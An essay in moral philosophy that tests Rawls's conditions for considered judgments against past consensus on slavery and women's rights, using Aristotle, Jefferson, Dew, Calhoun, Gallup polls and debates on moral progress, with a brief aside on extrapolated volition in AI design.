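# Past moral consensus on slavery and women's rights as a test of the criteria for considered judgments

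## What is a considered judgment, and how can history test the criteria for one?

In moral philosophy, a considered judgment is a moral judgment that someone makes confidently and calmly, with no personal stake in the answer and a wish to get it right. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) gave the term this meaning and proposed that moral theory should start only from such judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, moral and political philosophers who reason from judgments to principles usually follow him.

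The history of slavery makes the proposal harder to accept. In the first book of the *Politics*, Aristotle asks whether anyone is a slave by nature. He knows that some people call slavery unjust because it rests on force, but after considering the arguments he concludes that slavery is both beneficial and just for some human beings. He seems neither frightened nor hesitant in the passage. Aristotle owned slaves, so a strict reader could reject his judgment because he had a stake in it. But many people who owned no slaves agreed with him, in his own time and long after, and for centuries there was similar agreement that women should have no part in government. If some of those people were confident and calm and had nothing to gain, then a conviction can meet all of Rawls's conditions and still be a grave moral error. The same may be true of some convictions people hold today.

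### Rawls's conditions and their versions

In *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971 and quoted here from the revised edition), Rawls (1999) states three conditions for considered judgments. The confidence condition excludes judgments "made with hesitation, or in which we have little confidence". The calm condition excludes those "given when we are upset or frightened", and the disinterest condition excludes those given "when we stand to gain" from one answer or the other. The disinterest condition also covers a judge who stands to lose from one answer, since that judge would gain from the opposite one.

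Rawls discards these judgments because they are likely to be wrong or to reflect too much attention to the judge's own interests. The remaining judgments are made in circumstances where the usual excuses for a mistake are absent. He assumes that the person judging has the ability, the opportunity and the desire to reach a correct decision, or at least no desire to avoid one. He adds that these criteria are not specific to morality, since people would use much the same ones to pick out a trustworthy judgment on any subject. For example, people would distrust a referee whose daughter was playing or who feared the crowd.

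These conditions all concern the judge's situation and state of mind. They don't limit the content of the judgment, and this is their most important feature for a test against history.

An earlier version, in Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), required much more. It began by describing a competent moral judge, who has at least normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case and what an average intelligent person knows about the world, and is reasonable. Being reasonable, for Rawls, means following the evidence, looking for reasons on both sides, keeping an open mind and allowing for one's own prejudices. The judge also needs "sympathetic knowledge" of the interests in conflict, and must weigh each as carefully as if it were his own. Rawls deliberately did not define competence by a person's opinions. He wanted to test moral principles against the verdicts of competent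 judges, and the test would be circular if accepting the principles were what made someone competent. He also refused to tie competence to race or class, because he regarded doing so as a mark of ideology.

The judgments of competent judges then had to meet seven more conditions. Most of the conditions other than the familiar three have no explicit counterpart in the later book.

| Requirement | 1951 paper | *A Theory of Justice* |
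|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The judge feels certain | The judge does not hesitate or have little confidence |
| Calm | The judge is safe from punishment and other foreseeable consequences of the verdict | The judge is not upset or frightened |
| Disinterest | The judge does not stand to gain in an immediate and personal way | The judge does not stand to gain from either answer |
| Kind of case | An actual conflict of interests, preferably a familiar one | No condition |
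| Inquiry | Careful study of the facts, and a fair chance for everyone concerned to state their side | No separate condition |
| Agreement | Competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way | No condition |
| Use of principles | The judge does not consciously apply ethical principles | No condition |

Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022) trace these changes in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* and note that Rawls no longer explicitly mentions the competent judge from *A Theory of Justice* onwards. A Harvard seminar handout, *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007), notes that he also dropped the rule against consciously applying principles. Accounts of the later criteria differ slightly. Rechnitzer and Schmidt allow steadiness over time to substitute for confidence, and another handout from the same seminar, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), adds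 knowledge of the relevant facts. All these accounts include the three conditions that Rawls spells out in *A Theory of Justice*, which are the ones tested here.

The dropped requirements matter for slavery. A citizen of a slave society who had never heard an enslaved person's side of the case could pass the later version but would fail the 1951 version, which requires a hearing for everyone concerned. The agreement condition would probably have helped less, because where nearly all the recognised judges approve of an institution, their agreement counts in its favour.

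Rawls's own examples of secure judgments come from this same stretch of history. He writes that we are confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, that we think we have examined these matters carefully and impartially, and that any conception of justice must fit such convictions. He calls them "provisional fixed points" and says that even these are open to revision. In his later book *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement*, in a passage that Rechnitzer and Schmidt quote, he describes some fixed points as judgments we never expect to withdraw, and gives Abraham Lincoln's remark as an example: "If slavery is not wrong, nothing is wrong." Lincoln wrote that in 1864, during a civil war in which many of his countrymen believed just as firmly that slavery was right, so its rightness was a fixed point for them.

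### Reflective equilibrium, and the rule for what enters it

Rawls starts from considered judgments and looks for general principles that would yield them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, he changes one or the other, going back and forth until the principles and judgments agree. He calls the result reflective equilibrium.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, describe an imaginary woman, Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. Her beliefs include that hard work deserves a reward, that taxes should provide a good life for everyone, and that the American economic system is unjust. On reflection she suspects that she holds the last of these out of envy of the very rich, or because she does not understand the economy, so she filters it out. She then compares two principles. Under the first, a society should maximise total well-being.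 This fits her view of taxation but conflicts with her view that hard work deserves a reward. Under the second, everyone should have fair and equal access to social advantage, and people should keep what they deserve under rules that do the most for the worst off. The second principle fits her beliefs better, but it leads her to give up the idea that taxes should secure a good life for everyone, and she now thinks that they should pay for education and healthcare.

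Oona would have reached a narrow reflective equilibrium if she had looked only for the principle closest to her existing beliefs and resolved the small conflicts between them. A wide reflective equilibrium requires her to weigh rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories about the world. She does some of this. She believes that determinism is true and leaves no room for moral responsibility, which threatens the idea that anyone deserves anything, so she has to decide whether to revise her ethics or her metaphysics. Rawls held that moral philosophy is concerned with the wide kind, in which a person's sense of justice may change radically. He doubted that anyone can fully reach it, because nobody can examine every possible conception of justice. He also left open whether the judgments a person starts from affect the equilibrium they reach. If they do, an error in those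 judgments may never be corrected, which makes the criteria for selecting them important.

Philosophers disagree about how much that rule should exclude. Rechnitzer and Schmidt distinguish a weak filter, which removes only judgments made under obvious sources of error, from a strong filter, which admits only judgments that people already have positive reason to believe. Suppose that a calm and confident man who owns no slaves judges slavery to be just. A weak filter admits his judgment because nothing obvious has distorted it, but a strong filter excludes it until someone gives a good reason for it. Rawls's filter is weak, so passing it gives a judgment no justification. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue that a judgment with no rational credibility at all could meet Rawls's conditions, so they favor a strong filter. Rechnitzer and Schmidt would instead drop the filter and leave all the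 sorting to reflection. A strong filter also has a difficulty, since someone must settle what counts as a good reason before reflection begins, and Aristotle thought he had given reasons for slavery.

The rule for entry also matters to one proposal about artificial intelligence. Some writers have proposed that an advanced AI should aim at extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this in 2004 under the name "coherent extrapolated volition". Part of its appeal is that the AI would not have to treat people's present mistakes as final. But the extrapolation has to start from what people judge and want now, including judgments made in a panic or for profit. The designers need a rule for which of these judgments count as evidence of people's values and which count as noise. They also need a standard for good reflection,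 or "reflected longer" has no definite meaning. Rawls's conditions are an obvious candidate for the rule and could help with the standard. An extrapolation run under those conditions in 1750 would have included whatever defences of slavery met them, and would have had to rely on later reflection to remove them.

### How the historical test works

The test is to take moral judgments that were once common and that nearly everyone now holds to be wrong, and check whether the people who made them were sure, were calm, and had nothing to gain or lose. If they met all three conditions, the criteria wrongly admit their judgment as considered.

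A filter can also wrongly exclude a judgment that people now hold to be right, and each condition can do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint pull towards equality and liberty. The confidence condition would make him discard these hesitant judgments, even though they are his better ones. The seminar handout *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* challenges the calm condition by raising the possibility that people recognise gross wrongs more accurately when they are outraged than when they are calm. Edward, in *Three assumptions of Rawlsian reflective equilibrium*, similarly considers a person who hears a strong argument for doing something but feels uneasy and refuses. Edward thinks that openness to such feelings is part of ordinary decency, though he grants that they can easily mislead. The starkest case is an enslaved woman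 who judges that slavery is wrong. She stands to gain her freedom if others agree, so a literal reading of the disinterest condition excludes her judgment.

Counting only the errors that get through would be misleading, because a very strict filter would score well by removing nearly everything. What matters is how the share of right judgments that pass compares with the share of wrong ones. In terms of odds:

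*odds that an admitted judgment is right = odds before filtering × (share of right judgments that pass ÷ share of wrong judgments that pass)*

Suppose, for illustration, that half of a society's moral judgments are right, and that 80 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones meet the criteria. Then about 57 per cent of the judgments that pass are right, up from 50. If 60 per cent of each kind pass, the criteria exclude many wrong judgments, but the share that are right stays at 50 per cent. If right judgments pass less often than wrong ones, people would do better without the criteria. The real figures are unknown, because nobody can take a census of past moral opinion and the surviving record overrepresents people who could write and publish. Historical cases can show that a kind of failure happens, and sometimes why, but they give only a rough idea of how often.

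Rawls also did not claim that the conditions guarantee truth, so such cases cannot refute him on that point. He says that considered judgments "are no doubt subject to certain irregularities and distortions" even under favourable circumstances, and he had already allowed in 1951 that they may contain confusions, which people can best discover by comparing them with well-tested principles. He treats the Inquisition this way in the same 1951 paper. Inquisitors justified their proceedings by the belief that heretics increase the number of the damned. Rawls finds the proceedings unjust because that belief has no acceptable evidence behind it, and one of his principles forbids overriding people's claims on such a basis. He reaches this verdict by applying the principle, at a later stage than the filter for considered judgments, and does not ask whether the inquisitors were calm or disinterested.

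Rawls did claim that judgments meeting his conditions are more likely to be correct than those that fail them, and history can help test that claim. Rechnitzer and Schmidt read the conditions as excluding obvious sources of error without promising to lead to truth. That is a fair reading of *A Theory of Justice*, but even there Rawls calls the discarded judgments likely to be erroneous or self-interested, and in 1951 he wanted to select the judgments "most likely to be correct". If the conditions admit the defence of slavery about as readily as the case against it, they do not select the judgments more likely to be correct on one of the questions where it mattered most.

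A defender of Rawls can reply that, as Kauppinen and Hirvelä point out, Rawls sometimes describes the search for reflective equilibrium as a way to find out what moral conception people actually hold, setting aside the question of moral truth. On that reading, a slaveholder's considered judgments may accurately describe the slaveholder's sense of justice, and the filter has not failed. But Kauppinen and Hirvelä also observe that most later writers treat the method as a way to justify moral beliefs. The historical test is meant for people who use the method this way, because they need to know how often judgments that meet the conditions are wrong. The test also assumes that today's verdict on slavery and women's rights is correct, which needs its own defence.

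## How wide was the old consensus, and by what standard do we call it wrong?

Few people today doubt that slavery was wrong or that women should be able to vote. It is less well known how many people once thought otherwise, and whether enslaved people and women themselves agreed. The answers to both questions are different for slavery than for the subordination of women.

### Slavery up to the abolition movement

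Aristotle's defence of slavery in *Politics* rests on the claim that everything in nature made of parts has a part that rules and a part that obeys. He argues that the soul rules the body, the intellect rules the appetites, and the male rules the female, and that tame animals are better off under human rule because it keeps them alive. He then argues that some people differ from others as much as the body differs from the soul. In his view, the best these people can do is bodily work, and they can follow reasoning but can't reason for themselves. He concludes that they are slaves by nature and are better off with a master. Later he explains this in terms of the capacity to deliberate about what to do, which he says a slave lacks, a woman has "without authority", and a child has in an immature form.

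Aristotle mentions the critics who call slavery unjust only briefly and doesn't name them. They argue that slave and free differ only by law, not by nature. According to Tales of Times Forgotten's *Did Abolitionism Exist in Ancient Greece and Rome?* (2019), their argument is probably the closest thing to a serious attack on slavery that survives from classical Greece. A later commentator on Aristotle preserves a similar line from Alcidamas, who taught rhetoric in Athens a little before him: God set all people free, and nature has made no one a slave.

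Aristotle concedes a good deal to these critics. By custom, captives in war belonged to the victors, and he agrees that capture does not prove that someone deserves to be a slave. The war may have been unjust, and men of the highest rank can be captured and sold. He also admits that the bodies of natural slaves and free men often do not differ, so a natural slave is hard to recognise. He says that master and slave do not share an interest where slavery rests only on law and force. Taken at his word, he condemns some of the slavery around him, but he does not ask which slaves should go free.

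The Stoics, whose views appear alongside Aristotle's in a Fordham University collection of ancient texts, held that nobody is a slave from birth. They also taught that only the wise man is free and that bad men are slaves, which makes slavery a matter of character. A Stoic could believe this and still keep slaves, as the Roman philosopher Seneca did.

The standard history for the following centuries is David Brion Davis's trilogy on the "problem of slavery" in Western thought. In *The Problem of Abolition in the Age of Capitalism*, the historian Manisha Sinha finds convincing his central claim that slavery caused real tension in Western philosophy and religion, but that European writers broadly left the institution unquestioned until as late as the eighteenth century. Christian thinkers had treated it as a punishment for sin. Grotius, Pufendorf, Hobbes and Locke did not condemn it, although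 they made slavery easier to criticise by dropping some of the traditional justifications. Locke placed it outside the social contract, as a continuation of the state of war. Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French political theorist, was one of the few who did question slavery, and Sinha notes that a runaway slave inspired him.

Most people who accepted slavery probably had no theory like Aristotle's. The Nation's *Slavery in the Modern World*, a review of the trilogy, describes a more resigned attitude, in which slavery was one imperfect part of a social order that was bound to be imperfect. Some of these people may never have judged whether slavery was wrong, and their silence shows only that they didn't object. The clearest evidence for the test therefore comes from people who considered the question and answered it.

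Opposition became organised in the eighteenth century, first among Quakers and other dissenting Protestants, who came to see slavery as a sin in itself. Davis's first volume, as The Nation's *The New World Order* recounts, describes slavery as entirely respectable before the middle of the century and widely reviled by the 1780s. In 1833 Parliament passed a law to end slavery in the British Empire. But a new consensus had not replaced the old one everywhere. In the United States the defenders of slavery became bolder in the 1830s, and on the eve of the Civil War there were more slaves in the Western Hemisphere than ever before. In 1857 the *Times* of London wrote that emancipation had never been a more distant prospect.

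Davis wrote about the West. His work does not show how people in other slaveholding societies judged the institution.

### Women, from coverture to the opinion polls

Under coverture, a doctrine of English common law that Britain's American colonies inherited, marriage merged a woman's legal identity into her husband's. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that marriage suspended her legal existence. Her wages and movable property became her husband's, and she generally could not make a contract or sue in her own name. Legislatures in Britain and the United States abolished much of this during the nineteenth century. Women mostly gained the vote later. New Zealand let women vote in national elections from 1893, the United States amended its constitution in 1920, and Britain gave women the vote on the same terms as men in 1928. Swiss men rejected women's suffrage in a referendum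 in 1959 and accepted it in 1971.

Nobody polled the public about coverture, so historians have to infer opinion from laws that men made and from what people published. Measurement begins in the 1930s, when the American pollster George Gallup asked national samples about women. His polling organisation reports that in 1936, 18 per cent of Americans approved of a married woman earning money in business or industry if her husband could support her, and 72 per cent disapproved. In 1937, 33 per cent were willing to support a female candidate for president "if she were qualified in every other respect", and 64 per cent were not.

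Pollsters have asked both questions again, or close versions of them. YouGov asked 1,119 American adults about married women's work in October 2025. A month earlier, American University surveyed 801 registered voters about women in politics, as WIA Report's *Four in Ten Voters Say They Personally Know Someone Who Would Not* (2025) describes. The Miami Herald reports that 82 per cent of these voters would consider voting for a "qualified" woman.

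| Year | Would vote for a woman for president (%) | Approve of a wife working when her husband can support her (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1936 | – | 18 |
| 1937 | 33 | – |
| 1938 | – | 22 |
| 1945 | 33 | – |
| 1949 | 48 | – |
| 1955 | 52 | – |
| 1969 | – | 55 |
| 1993 | – | 86 |
| 2020 | 93 | – |
| 2025 | 82 (American University) | 88 (YouGov) |

The long rise in both columns is too large for changes in wording to explain, but the smaller movements mean little. Gallup points out that the 1937 question about a woman president did not mention party. Later versions specified that the voter's own party had nominated her, which makes it easier to say yes. The 2025 figure comes from a different pollster, with different wording and a different sample, so it doesn't show that support has fallen since 2020. Even the oldest figures vary with the source. *Gallups galore*, a selection of early polls, puts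 opposition to working wives in 1936 at 82 per cent, apparently by counting everyone who did not say yes as opposed. For 1938, Gallup reports 78 per cent disapproval and SSRIC reports 75 per cent.

Gallup's *A Sea Change in Support for Working Women* repeats George Gallup's own caution that women in the Depression would have been competing with men for scarce jobs, which may have lowered support for working wives who did not need the money. Some of the 72 per cent may therefore have been judging how to share out scarce work, and might have answered differently in a boom.

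The majorities were also smaller than the word "consensus" suggests. In 1937, a third of Americans were willing to elect a woman president, and two-thirds thought women should be able to serve on juries. American women had been voting for 17 years by then, so the polls record the later stages of an older agreement, which had probably been wider when no woman could vote. Parts of it lasted until at least 1993, when 43 per cent still agreed that society generally does better if the man is the achiever outside the home and the woman looks after the home and family, although 86 per cent approved of wives working.

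### Who agreed, and who had no say

The Nation's review of Davis's trilogy includes the remark that slaves have always known slavery is wrong, which changes how one should describe the agreement about it. Davis was explaining how people who did not suffer under slavery came to object to it.

The remark may be too strong for the ancient world. A person can hate being a slave without thinking that nobody should be one, and many Roman freedmen went on to own slaves. The evidence is much better for the Atlantic world of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, who had both been enslaved, published attacks on slavery, and Sinha criticises Davis for tending to ignore abolitionists of African descent. William Still, a free Black man who helped fugitives in Philadelphia, wrote that meeting them taught him how many slaves had "deeply thought on the subject of their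 freedom". In the Caribbean sugar colonies, enslaved people far outnumbered everyone else, so a poll of all the inhabitants would very probably have gone against slavery, even though nearly every newspaper, court and assembly there upheld it.

So it is false that nearly everyone in those colonies agreed. What the record supports is that nearly everyone with a public voice agreed.

Women are a harder case, because many of them shared the view that restricted them. Some had always dissented. Mary Astell, for example, argued in 1694 that women's supposed inferiority came from their social disadvantages. But when pollsters asked women, most gave the same answer as men. PBS's *Women at Work* notes that in 1936 overwhelming majorities of both sexes said a wife should not earn money if her husband could support her. In December 1945, 37 per cent of women and 29 per cent of men said they would vote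 for a well-qualified woman for president, while 51 per cent of women said they would not. A generation earlier, some women had organised against women's suffrage. Asking the people affected would have overturned the supposed agreement about slavery in many places, but it would have moved the figures on a woman president or working wives by a few points.

This does not affect the test of the conditions on an individual's judgment, because that test needs only one calm, confident and disinterested defender of slavery. But it does make Rawls's 1951 agreement condition look even weaker, since the recognised judges may all agree while half the population disagrees and has no public voice.

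### Drift or discovery

A defender of slavery in 1750 could have run the same historical test with the scoring reversed, counting the judgment of every calm and disinterested abolitionist as an error that the criteria had failed to exclude. He and people today would each say the other had scored the test wrongly.

One response is that neither side is right, because values only drift. Phil Goetz's online essay *Value evolution* challenges readers to describe a possible history in which people today would believe that the values of several centuries ago were better than their own, and would go on believing it for a hundred years without changing. He thinks nobody can, because a society that preferred the older values would already hold them. If so, people would believe in moral progress whatever had happened, and their belief is not evidence of it. Some readers objected that for much of history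 people believed values were in decline, as in the Greek myth of the Ages of Man. Another reader replied that those people thought their ancestors had lived up to the common standards better, not that the ancestors had better standards. That reply seems right, and so does Goetz's narrower point that people's approval of today's values is no evidence for those values.

Goetz is much less convincing on why values change. He claims that people adopt a moral advance when it profits those in power. On his account, the American North rejected slavery because its growing season was too short to make keeping slaves worthwhile, and farm machinery was about to make slavery uneconomical in the South too. One reader replied that machines did not take over cotton picking until the middle of the twentieth century. Davis, in The Nation's account, agrees with recent scholars that slavery was dynamic and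 expanding in the mid-nineteenth century. Britain's conduct is even harder to explain by profit. When Parliament freed 800,000 people, it paid their owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the national budget, and Caribbean sugar production then plummeted.

The philosopher Michael Huemer takes the opposite view, that values have been converging on the truth. The blogger Scott Alexander summarises and attacks Huemer's case in Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals*, a dialogue in which one speaker calls the summary uncharitable. In that summary, Huemer argues that many countries have moved in the same direction on slavery, torture, free speech, democracy and women's rights over the last few centuries. These changes fit together, which would be surprising if values drifted at random. A good explanation would be that objective moral truths exist and people have gradually been finding them.

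Agreement is good evidence when people reach it independently and nothing else explains it, and Alexander denies that either condition holds. He points out that powerful men all over the world now wear ties because the fashion spread, and that India has a parliament and a bill of rights partly because Britain had them. He also asks what the argument would have supported in 1750. Europe had been colonising other continents for three hundred years, so a philosopher who trusted the trend would have concluded that colonialism was right.

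Alexander's alternative explanation is wealth. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that richer nations hold more of these liberal values and that nations acquire them as they grow richer. Huemer had replied that a gene that makes people liberal when their society is rich would have had no time to evolve, since nearly all humans have lived in poor societies. Hanson answers that nobody can trace most values back to genes, so the lack of a genetic explanation is only a weak objection. For slavery, Alexander also points to temptation. The South could grow cotton and the North could not, so Southerners had a strong reason to invent excuses for slavery, while Northerners lost nothing by keeping their principles.

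Alexander's criticism weakens the argument from convergence too much for it to establish that slavery was wrong. Davis's view that the Confederacy could well have won the Civil War, and that slavery in the American South would then have lasted well into the twentieth century, supports the same conclusion. Huemer could still be right, since a war can keep people from accepting a moral truth, but if the Confederacy had won, the direction of history in 1900 would have been a poor guide to that truth.

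Still, the explanation from temptation gives some support to the present verdict. If Southerners defended slavery because they profited from it, and people today reject it because they gain nothing from it, then the present verdict was formed under better conditions. Alexander comes close to saying so when he allows that concern about harm may be the value that would always have prevailed, other things being equal. But a defender of Rawls cannot rest the whole verdict on this explanation, because doing so assumes that disinterested judgments are better, which is one of the conditions being tested. The case against slavery has to rest mainly on what slavery did to people and on the falsehoods its defenders relied on.

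### What the test needs from moral realism

The historical test doesn't depend on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Someone who regrets several expensive purchases can ask whether a rule of waiting a week would have prevented them, without believing there is an objectively correct way to spend money. Similarly, a person who rejects slavery but doubts that moral facts exist can ask whether Rawls's conditions would have admitted the judgments they reject. If so, they have a reason not to rely heavily on those conditions now.

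Part of the test does not require a verdict on slavery. Suppose two men in 1750 judged slavery calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain, and one defended it while the other condemned it. They contradict each other, so at least one mistaken judgment met the conditions, whichever man was right. We need a verdict only to compare how often right and wrong judgments meet them.

The test fails for a strict relativist, who thinks slavery was right for the societies that accepted it. On that view the two men do not really contradict each other, and there was no error that the criteria should have excluded.

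A person who thinks values merely drift can still use the test, but has to be careful when applying it to the present. We would have reason to doubt one of our judgments if our descendants came to reject it by reasoning that we would accept ourselves, but not if they rejected it only because their circumstances had changed.

A thought experiment in Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Don't Be An Asch-Hole*, named after Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, helps to separate these possibilities. A Southerner from the early 1800s spends a few years in the present among people who all think slavery is wrong. Alexander expects that he would soon agree with them, and wonders what would happen if he then went home. If he had merely conformed, he would conform again and go back to defending slavery. If he had come to see arguments he had missed before, he would return a little wiser than his neighbours.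 Nobody can run the experiment, but it defines the difference between drifting and learning.

### Errors of fact and errors of value

Alexander doubts that his Southerner would learn many new facts. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and became a famous writer and orator, was plainly intelligent, but Alexander says this changed nobody's mind. If Alexander is right, the defence of slavery did not depend on mistaken beliefs about Black people's abilities.

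Jorati (2024), in *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments*, sets out the defence of slavery with one premise about value and one about fact. The value premise is that people may enslave anyone who naturally lacks a certain characteristic, such as the ability to plan. The factual premise is that Black people naturally lack it. Aristotle's argument divides in the same way. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Aristotle's Defense of Slavery* (2019) explains that he often writes about what would be just if natural slaves existed, and that whether any exist is a further question.

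Most of the antislavery writers whom Jorati discusses attacked the second premise. They usually granted that enslaved people seemed inferior in some way but argued that slavery was the cause. John Woolman, a Quaker tailor from New Jersey, asked white readers in 1754 whether they would be any less abject if they and their ancestors had lived in constant servitude, without books and under general contempt. The English theologian John Wesley supported this explanation in 1774 by arguing that Africans who lived free in Africa, with the same motives and opportunities as Europeans, were not inferior to them in any way. Equiano asked in 1789 whether Europeans had taken any trouble to teach Africans their language and customs, and whether slavery did not itself "depress the mind".

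We can also use this kind of error to answer part of the objection that the test judges the past by present opinion. Defenders of slavery claimed that Black people were naturally less able to reason, which was false by a standard of evidence they themselves accepted.

Because the strategy left the first premise unchallenged, at least for the sake of argument, other writers could say that slavery had made people unfit for freedom and that emancipation should wait. That premise is false by present standards, whatever the facts are. Some people are born with intellectual disabilities so severe that they cannot plan their own lives, and hardly anyone now thinks this would make it permissible to own them. Aristotle could therefore have been right that such people exist and still have been wrong about what others may do to them. Other defences of slavery made no claim about ability. Under the law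 of war, captives belonged to the victors however clever they were, so better information about the captives would not have refuted this defence.

For women, some of the old poll questions come close to separating the two kinds of error, because they described the woman as the more capable candidate or worker. A December 1945 question asked people whether they would vote for a woman if their usual party nominated her and she "seemed best qualified for the job". A respondent who thought that women made poor leaders could still have said yes, since this one seemed the best available, but 55 per cent said no. A 1946 Roper poll described by YouGov asked whom a business should lay off if it had to choose between a more efficient married woman and a less efficient married man, and nearly three-quarters chose the woman. A belief that women were less capable cannot easily explain these answers, though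 other factual beliefs may have influenced them, such as a belief that foreign governments would not respect a woman or that a man's family would go hungry without his wages.

The two kinds of error are often hard to separate, because people find some factual beliefs convenient. Alexander suggests that a society that needed an excuse to make others grow its cotton might turn an ordinary suspicion of strangers into a system of racism. In that case the false belief about ability would result partly from slavery, and someone who gave it up might look for another justification. Rawls's 1951 requirement that a competent judge know the facts could have excluded the claim about Africans' abilities, at least once Wesley and others had published evidence against it. It would not have excluded the judgment of a voter who accepted that a woman was the best candidate and still thought the job should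 go to a man.

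## Would a demand for confidence have removed these judgments?

The confidence condition discards judgments made with hesitation, so it would have removed the defence of slavery only if its defenders had been unsure of themselves. In the 1770s and 1780s some of Virginia's most prominent slaveholders were unwilling to defend slavery, but fifty years later their successors wrote in its defence as though no doubt were possible.

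### Slaveholders who doubted

In January 1773 the Virginia lawyer and politician Patrick Henry thanked Robert Pleasants, a Quaker, for a book against the slave trade. In his letter, *Patrick Henry to Robert Pleasants*, he calls slavery an "Abominable Practice" that conflicts with the Bible and with liberty, and says that every thinking, honest man rejects it in theory. He then admits that he owns slaves he bought himself, and that he keeps them because living without them would be inconvenient. He writes, "I will not, I cannot justify it." He expects a chance to abolish slavery one day. Until then, he suggests, Virginians should treat their slaves leniently and pass on to their descendants both the slaves and an abhorrence of slavery.

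Henry condemned slavery without hesitation, although he was reluctant to act. His condemnation would therefore have met the confidence condition, and he held no judgment in favour of slavery for it to remove. Applying the condition would not have helped his slaves, because it only sorts what people think, and Henry already thought slavery was wrong.

Thomas Jefferson discusses slavery in *Query XVIII* of his *Notes on the State of Virginia*, published in London in 1787. He warns that people find it hard to judge the manners of their own nation because habit has made those manners familiar. He describes masters in Virginia raging at their slaves while the masters' children watch and learn to do the same. He doubts that a nation's liberties are secure once its people stop believing that liberty is a gift from God. "I tremble for my country when I reflect that God is just," he writes, and he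 hopes for a total emancipation to which the masters consent. Jefferson owned slaves all his adult life and freed very few of them.

In another chapter, Query XIV, Jefferson proposes that Black people are inferior to white people in body and mind, but he offers this "as a suspicion only". The confidence condition was designed to exclude hesitant judgments, so it would have excluded this one, which was false and useful to slaveholders.

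Henry and Jefferson may have been more troubled than their neighbours. In 1790 Pleasants, the Quaker who had sent Henry the book, wrote to a Virginia newspaper (*To the Printer*) that he found it strange that writers condemned emancipation without trying to justify slavery. He was not a neutral witness, because he was campaigning against these writers. But *The Proslavery Argument in the Early Republic, 1790-1830*, a University of Virginia dissertation, also concludes that most Southerners in 1790 either accepted slavery quietly or were apologetic about it. An apologetic slaveholder had little confidence in any defence of slavery, so the condition would have excluded his judgment. A slaveholder who quietly accepted slavery may never have doubted it, and if asked, he might have said with complete confidence that it was acceptable.

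### A more confident defence

In August 1831 Nat Turner, an enslaved preacher, led a revolt in Southampton County, Virginia. The following winter the state legislature debated ending slavery and decided against it. Mark recounts in *T. R. Dew's A Review of the Debate in the Virginia Legislature* that Governor John Floyd then invited Thomas Dew, a professor at the College of William and Mary, to review the debate and publish a clear conclusion.

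Dew answers Jefferson's chapter directly in *Review of the Debate in the Virginia Legislature*. He says masters are often kind, and that a child who watches a kind master learns benevolence. Jefferson had described slaves as enemies of their masters, but Dew has "no hesitation in affirming" that the slaves of a good master are his most devoted friends. In the first published version of the essay, which the historian Drew Gilpin Faust reprints in *The Ideology of Slavery*, Dew claims to have given abolition the most mature consideration he could. He compares the force of his reasoning to that of a mathematical proof.

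However, while Dew claims to have proved that every plan for freeing and deporting the slaves is impracticable, he is less sure whether slavery is an evil. Faust finds that Dew alternates between accepting that it is and challenging the idea. According to a VQR review of a history of the Virginia debate, he even looked forward to a Virginia without slaves, because he thought the state was too far north for slave labour to be profitable.

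The confidence condition would have excluded Dew's wavering judgments about whether slavery is an evil, but this would have made little difference to his conclusion. Dew replies to the objection that slavery is wrong "in the abstract" by saying that the answer to such questions depends on circumstances. He argues that if Virginians cannot end slavery without doing greater harm to both masters and slaves, no rule of conscience condemns them for keeping it. He was confident that they could not end it without such harm, so his judgment that Virginia should keep its slaves would have met the condition.

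John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, had no such doubts. Teaching American History's *Speech on Abolition Petitions* explains that abolitionists turned to petitioning Congress after postmasters, with President Andrew Jackson's agreement, stopped delivering the many pamphlets they had mailed to the South in 1835. On 6 February 1837 Calhoun spoke against receiving the petitions. In *Remarks of Mr. Calhoun, on the Reception of Abolition Petitions*, he refuses to admit "even by implication" that slavery in the South is an evil, and calls it "a positive good". He argues that Africans had become more civilised under slavery than ever before, that some people in every wealthy society had lived on the labour of others, and that old or sick slaves were better off than the inmates of European poorhouses. He also asserts as fact the difference in intellect between the races that Jefferson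 had only suspected, and says he speaks with "full knowledge and a thorough examination of the subject".

An invented example shows how much such a change could matter. Suppose that 100 Virginians have thought about slavery and half of them consider it wrong. If 40 of the 50 critics are confident but only 15 of the 50 defenders are, the condition admits 55 judgments, of which 73 per cent are right. If the number of confident defenders then rises to 45 and the critics don't change, the condition admits 85 judgments, of which only 47 per cent are right. Without the condition, 50 per cent would be right.

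### How sharp was the change?

The historian John Patrick Daly reports in *Proslavery Writing* that historians no longer accept the simple formula, often found in textbooks, that the South defended slavery as a "necessary evil" before 1831 and as a "positive good" afterwards. Most Southern writers defended slavery only as the South practised it, and many admitted that it would and even should pass away. But Daly also says historians agree that the arguments changed significantly after 1831, and he describes the later defences as full of moral and intellectual certainty.

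Larry Tise (2004) departs further from the textbook account in *Proslavery*, first published in 1987, by placing the origins of American proslavery thought in conservative New England. According to his publisher's summary, most slaveowners in the 1830s would still have called slavery an evil that should end as soon as possible. According to the four reviews collected in TCU's *Proslavery*, Tise examined 91 defences of slavery published between 1701 and 1865 and found that their arguments stayed much the same. He also found that British writers in the West Indies described slavery as a positive good before the South took up the idea. One reviewer objects that 91 tracts are few for so long a period. Another points out that Tise relies heavily on clergymen and counts any argument against interfering with slavery as proslavery.

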